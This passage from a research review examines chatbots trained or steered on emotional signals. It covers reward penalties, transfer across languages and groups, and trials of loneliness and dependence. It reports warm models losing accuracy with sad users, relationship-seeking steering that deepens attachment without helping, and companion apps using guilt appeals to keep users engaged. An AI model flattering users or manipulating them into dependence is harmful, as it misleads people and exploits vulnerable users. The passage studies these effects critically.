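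This experiment lacked the control that the researchers had found missing in the *Nature* study. They didn't train a version on the new dataset without changing the tone, so they can't separate the effect of adaptive tone from that of the examples. They also assigned a tone to each data source instead of each message. The student's message about salt and shouting contains a factual question, a moral question and distress, so no single tone would suit all of it.

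### Penalising mirrored emotion

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose penalising replies that reflect the user's emotion. They argue that chatbots which validate young people's anxieties may keep them from learning to manage those anxieties themselves. Their proposed reward is

$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} - \lambda_S \max\big(0,\ \text{sim}(E(x), E(y)) - \tau\big)$$

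Here $E$ turns the user's message $x$ and the reply $y$ into lists of numbers that represent their sentiment, and $\text{sim}$ measures how similar the lists are, up to a maximum of 1. The penalty starts once similarity exceeds $\tau$, and $\lambda_S$ sets its strength. The suggested values are 0.3 for $\tau$ and 0.1 for $\lambda_S$, so a reply with a similarity of 0.8 would lose 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05 points.

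Even a perfect emotional match would lower the reward by only 0.07 points. If $R_{\text{helpful}}$ came from a Bradley–Terry reward model, that would offset a preference of just 52% to 48%, so the proposed penalty may be far too weak to change much.

A larger penalty would create other problems, because matching a user's emotion is different from agreeing with them. When the student is miserable, "You did nothing wrong, and tomorrow will be wonderful!" could avoid the penalty because its sentiment is so different. "I'm sorry, that sounds awful, but shouting wasn't fair" might lose points for acknowledging the misery. A student happy about passing the exam would also be less likely to get enthusiastic congratulations.

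Jiao and colleagues would combine the penalty with a written set of principles for judging replies and a classifier that estimates how agitated the user is. Calm users would get ordinary warmth. If the estimate passed a threshold, the chatbot would become more neutral, ask for evidence and avoid unconditional validation. They acknowledge that such a chatbot could respond coldly to trauma or miss a crisis, and that their emphasis on objectivity may not suit every culture. They planned tests with experts, simulated users and adolescents but did not run them.

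The classifier may also react to the wrong feelings. In the *Nature* study, warm models lost the most accuracy with sad users, and sadness usually involves low arousal. The proposed training labels include hopelessness as well as agitation, so the classifier could detect some sad users. But a message like "I'm feeling down, and I think I was right about the salt" might score below the threshold, and the student who wrote it would still get the ordinary warm reply.

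## Transfer across tasks, languages and groups of people

A chatbot that comforts one English-speaking student well may do worse when the student asks for something other than comfort, or when another student writes in a different language or belongs to a group the model represents badly. It may also do worse with a real student than with the simulated ones it trained on. A model can manage one of these kinds of transfer without the others.

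### Other tasks

To show that a gain carries over to another task, researchers would train two versions of a model on the same conversations, include the affective signal in only one version's reward, and then compare them on tasks left out of training, including some where the pleasing answer is wrong. Existing studies cover parts of this design. RLVER's training hardly changed scores in mathematics and coding. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did as well as the originals on a multiple-choice knowledge test but worse when they answered freely.

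Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a more appealing model is also more useful. They computed a steering vector that increases relationship-seeking behaviour in Llama-3.1-70B, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. They applied it at five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (warm and sociable), and randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the five versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal, emotional topics or UK policy.

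On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but only 0.2 points more helpful, which could easily be chance. Compared with people who discussed policy, those who discussed emotional topics rated the model 3.9 points more likeable in the first session, but 4.3 points less helpful over the whole month. The helpfulness ratings measure whether people felt helped, which may differ from whether the answers were good.

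### English and Mandarin

To test transfer between languages, researchers should condition a model in one language, have it write in another, and ask native speakers to judge the result. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did some of this for English and Mandarin Chinese in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, using Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion).

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable kind of content. For each of 26 emotions, they collected words that people associate with it, such as "joyful" for joy, and kept up to ten whose features most resembled those of the emotion word. The features that these words activated formed the model's "emotion space" for the language being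 studied.

In one layer of Gemma, the English space had 8,249 features and the Chinese space had 7,947, and they shared 5,662. Two random selections of these sizes from the autoencoder's 16,384 features would share about 4,000, so the overlap was only about 1,700 features more than expected by chance.

The comparison with people is stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues trained a program to predict human ratings of valence and arousal for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words from the features. The features common to both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the full set, while features outside both emotion spaces did significantly worse. A program trained on English ratings also predicted Chinese ones, and vice versa, although less accurately than within one language. Valence was easier to predict than arousal.

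Statistical significance is weak evidence that these predictions were good, because with so many words a correlation just above 0.01 was significant. The paper shows the actual correlations in a bar chart. The ratings also describe isolated words, so a model can place "failed" correctly on both scales and still misread a Chinese student who plays down a failure out of politeness.

Some of the 26 emotion labels may not mean the same thing in the two languages. The Chinese label for "entrapment" is *xianjing*, which means a trap, not the feeling of being in one. The label for "disgust" is *yanfan*, which is closer to being fed up. A difference between the two emotion spaces could therefore come from how the labels were translated rather than from the cultures.

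Wu and colleagues then turned the features into steering vectors. They asked the models to write sentences containing each of 400 neutral English words and increased the steering strength in four steps. A classifier's score for the intended emotion rose at every step for all six emotions tested in both models. But no people rated the sentences, and the classifier was built for English.

The Chinese evidence consists of a few examples. In one, the model speaks as an elderly scientist accepting a Nobel Prize and is steered towards confusion. Its reply describes overwhelming loneliness and a pain that nobody understands, which is closer to sadness than to confusion. One passage in the paper says that each language had its own vectors, but the caption to the Chinese examples says that the vectors used there came from the English space. If the caption is right, the examples are direct, if anecdotal,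 evidence that an English emotion vector works on Chinese text.

### Twenty-eight languages

*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) collects nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, most of which have far less training text than English or Mandarin. Fluent speakers marked which of six emotions they thought the writer or speaker felt, so the labels record perceived emotion.

The researchers then had five language models label the texts after seeing eight examples. They scored each emotion with the F1 formula from Onen's thesis, where $B$ now counts texts that both the model and the annotators marked with the emotion, and $O$ counts texts that only one of them marked. The figures below are averages over the emotions, multiplied by 100:

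| Language | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-R1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 79.7 | 76.9 | 60.6 |
| Latin American Spanish | 72.3 | 73.3 | 61.3 |
| English | 55.7 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 40.4 | 39.6 | 34.1 |
| Yoruba | 25.0 | 27.4 | 23.7 |
| isiZulu | 22.0 | 20.4 | 21.5 |
| Emakhuwa | 20.4 | 19.1 | 19.0 |
| Average of all 28 | 49.7 | 49.2 | 47.1 |

Qwen's average score of 49.7 doesn't reflect how well it works for most of its users. It scored below 30 in five languages, all of them African: Swahili, isiXhosa, Yoruba, isiZulu and Emakhuwa.

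The gaps don't measure the effect of language alone, because the texts differ too. Annotators wrote the Hindi sentences to be emotional, and close to 80% of the Hindi test sentences carry a single label, which makes them easier to classify. Much of the African material comes from news.

Comparing Mozambican Portuguese with Emakhuwa largely avoids this problem, because the Emakhuwa texts are verified translations of the Portuguese ones. Qwen's score fell from 40.4 in Portuguese to 20.4 in Emakhuwa, and Llama's and DeepSeek's scores also roughly halved. Translation can lose some of the emotion, but most of the drop probably comes from how little Emakhuwa the models have learned.

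In *BRIGHTER*, Muhammad and colleagues also tested transfer by training smaller multilingual models on related languages and then testing them on one left out of training. One of these models, RemBERT, scored 51.2 on Swedish after training on other Germanic languages, which was better than any of the five large models. Transfer almost completely failed for Nigerian Pidgin, on which RemBERT scored 1.0 after training on Swahili and Yoruba.

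Models mostly did better when the instructions were in English, even for texts in another language, so translating a chatbot's instructions for local users could make it worse at reading their emotions. Muhammad and colleagues also point out that translated training data may not capture how a culture expresses emotion. Newer models may score higher than those tested, but developers would have to check each language to know.

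### How a high average hides a group

A correlation can conceal the same kind of failure as an average score. Suppose researchers compare a model's valence ratings with people's, and that both sets of ratings have the same average and spread in every group. The overall correlation is then

$$r = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the texts and $r_g$ is the correlation within that group. If 90% of the texts come from a group with a correlation of 0.9 and the rest from a group with a correlation of 0, the overall figure is 0.81. Even if the model rated the smaller group's texts exactly the wrong way round, with a correlation of −0.9, the overall figure would be 0.72. Many papers would report that as good agreement.

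Pooling can also produce a correlation that exists in neither group. If one group's texts are happier on average, a model that detects only which group wrote a text can score well overall, even though it can't tell which texts within a group are happy. Reporting each group separately, with enough texts from each to make the figures reliable, avoids this problem.

### Liberals and conservatives

Speakers of the same language can express emotion differently too. In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) define affective alignment as how closely the emotions and moral concerns in a model's text resemble those in a group's writing on the same subject. This differs from agreeing with the group, since two people can both support mask mandates while one expresses pride in the community and the other grief for the dead.

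He and colleagues collected tweets about COVID-19 and about *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court case on abortion. They classified the writers as liberal or conservative by the news outlets they shared. They then had 36 language models write 2,000 tweets on each of a range of narrower topics, such as mask mandates. Classifiers scored 11 emotions and five moral concerns, including care and fairness, in both the human and the generated tweets. Alignment over $n$ topics is

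$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1 - \mathrm{JSD}\big(\hat D(t_i), D(t_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\hat D(t_i)$ is the distribution of emotions in the model's tweets on topic $t_i$, and $D(t_i)$ is the distribution in the group's tweets. The Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD) compares each distribution with their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

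With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0 to 1, so an alignment of 1 means the distributions are identical. For emotions, the researchers also adjust the distributions so that confusing joy with love counts less than confusing joy with anger.

In an invented example without that adjustment, every tweet on a topic is either angry or optimistic. One group's tweets are 50% angry, another's are 60% angry, and a model's are 20% angry. The two groups have an alignment of 0.91 with each other. The model's alignment is 0.73 with the first group and 0.65 with the second. The model is closer to the first group, but much further from both groups than they are from each other.

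He and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested matched liberals and conservatives less well than the two groups matched each other. Every model was closer to liberals on COVID-19, but there was no significant difference on abortion. On mask mandates, the topic they examined most closely, GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 chat model wrote with much less anger and disgust, and much more optimism, than people did.

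On COVID-19, instructions to write from a liberal or conservative viewpoint brought 8 of the 12 models trained to follow instructions closer to the group they were supposed to imitate. But nearly all of them still matched that group less closely than liberals and conservatives matched each other, and all 12 remained closer to liberals even when they wrote as conservatives.

Some of the measured gap may come from the classifiers, since Alsadhan found that emotion classifiers trained on human posts did poorly on posts by models. The researchers argue that classifier errors matter little because the same classifiers scored both kinds of tweet, but that holds only if the errors are similar for both. The 36 models also date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may have a different tone.

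A low score isn't necessarily a fault, either. People often tweet because they are angry, and few would want a chatbot to answer a question about vaccines in the tone of an average tweet. He and colleagues leave open whether a model should match any group. The measure is most useful when someone requests a particular emotional tone, for example in a speech that should sound right to a conservative audience. It doesn't show whether conservatives feel well treated by a chatbot's replies. To find out, researchers would ask people from each group to talk to the same model and judge it by their own standards, then report the results by group.

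### Women and men

A model may also read the same event differently depending on who experiences it. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024) found that language models commonly attribute sadness and joy to women, and anger and pride to men. Across models, words such as "hysteria", "helpless" and "nurturing" appeared for women. The study attributes these patterns to social stereotypes that the models reproduce, rather than to actual differences in what women and men feel.

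Such a stereotype can change the help people get. If a boy and a girl both write that they failed an exam and that the teacher hates them, a model might treat him as angry and her as sad. It could then try to calm him down and comfort her, although both may be ashamed.

Comparing distributions, as He and colleagues do, can miss gender bias. Suppose a group of students has equal numbers of boys and girls, and half of each are angry and the rest are sad. A model that labels every boy angry and every girl sad would get the overall share of anger right and score 1, the maximum, for alignment with the students as a whole, even though half of its labels would be wrong. A better test changes only the gender in a message and checks whether the model's label or reply changes.

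Individuals within a group also differ. For example, the EEG decoder for mental effort was much more accurate for one participant than for the other.

### From simulated to real users

A blind comparison of the original and trained models could check RLVER's simulator. To show a lasting benefit for real users, researchers would also need to randomly assign people to the models, follow them for weeks, and measure how they feel, what they do and whether they still approve of the advice once they know the facts. Readers preferred PERM's replies in a blinded study, but that preference is weak evidence of how months of such replies would affect people.

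Longer trials exist, though mainly of chatbots that developers had not trained on simulated emotions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest, in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants typed, talked to a neutral voice, or talked to a voice that followed instructions to be more emotionally engaging. They discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. According to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers preregistered questions about whether these conditions would differ in loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The study's current abstract reports no significant effects of the conditions.

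In an earlier version, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported the more striking result that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. But the conditions affected that time, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the engaging voice. Adjusting for it therefore compares different kinds of people and loses the benefit of random assignment. At six minutes a day, for example, it compares unusually keen text users with typical users of the engaging voice.

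The March version also found that people who used the chatbot longer ended up lonelier and more dependent, and saw other people less. Because participants chose how long to talk, the trial can't show whether heavy use caused loneliness or lonely people used the chatbot more. Participants also started with very little dependence (1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5), and none averaged more than 28 minutes a day, so the results may not apply to people who confide in a chatbot for hours.

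### Liking less and wanting more

Kirk and colleagues' trial comes closest to testing a model conditioned on affect, because it varied how strongly the model sought a relationship. Their comparison of relationship-seeking with relationship-avoiding versions gave the following results, in points out of 100:

| What participants reported | Average difference | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The model is engaging | +7.4 | The lead shrank from 11 to 4 |
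| The model is helpful | +0.2 | Stable |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in all versions, faster with relationship-seeking |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all versions, faster with relationship-seeking |

Participants thus came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less while growing more attached to them. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the gap between liking and wanting that psychologists also study in addiction. The comparison is suggestive, but much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect that loss rather than a craving that grows with use.

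The most appealing versions sought a relationship only moderately, and stronger steering put people off. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. The relationship-seeking style initially had an 11-point lead in appeal, but most of it was gone after 20 sessions. This decline is the most important finding for training, because a reward based on first impressions would reflect the full initial lead. Conversations with simulated users in RLVER last at most ten turns, which is too short to show such a decline.

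### Loneliness and the choice of comparison

Studies of loneliness reach different conclusions partly because they compare chatbots with different things. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that, over seven days, people felt less lonely after each daily chatbot session. Loneliness also fell in the control group, perhaps because participants experienced the daily check-ins as caring, but on most days the chatbot group was less lonely after its session.

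Chatbots compare less favourably with human contact. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks, as described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% among those who used the chatbot or the journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. This result is compatible with a short lift after each chatbot session, since the study that found the lift mainly measured effects over an hour and this one mainly measured them over two weeks.

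How much dependence an AI companion appears to cause also depends on what it is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The paper also describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used tactics such as guilt appeals when users said goodbye. These tactics increased engagement, so continued use can reflect pressure as well as satisfaction.

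*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. The link could also run the other way, because people who see others less may seek out a companion. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* says that dependence and loss of human contact are documented in some subgroups, but that nobody has yet measured how much these agents cause them across the population.

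None of these trials compared a model trained on affective signals with the same model before that training. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's activations, and Fang and colleagues used instructions to make the voice engaging. Meta made this comparison when it trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions, but it measured only the reactions and the replies and did not test whether users became less lonely.

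| Transfer to | Strongest evidence for | Strongest evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Another task | RLVER's mathematics and coding scores hardly changed | Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more factual errors |
| Another language | Wu and colleagues predicted Chinese word ratings from English ones | In Muhammad and colleagues' data, scores roughly halved when the same texts were in Emakhuwa |
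| Another group | Instructions moved 8 of He and colleagues' 12 models towards the intended group's tone on COVID-19 | Nearly all stayed further from both groups than the groups were from each other |
| Real users | Readers preferred PERM's replies in a blinded study | Indirect: in Kirk and colleagues' trial, a steered model's appeal faded and psychosocial health did not improve |
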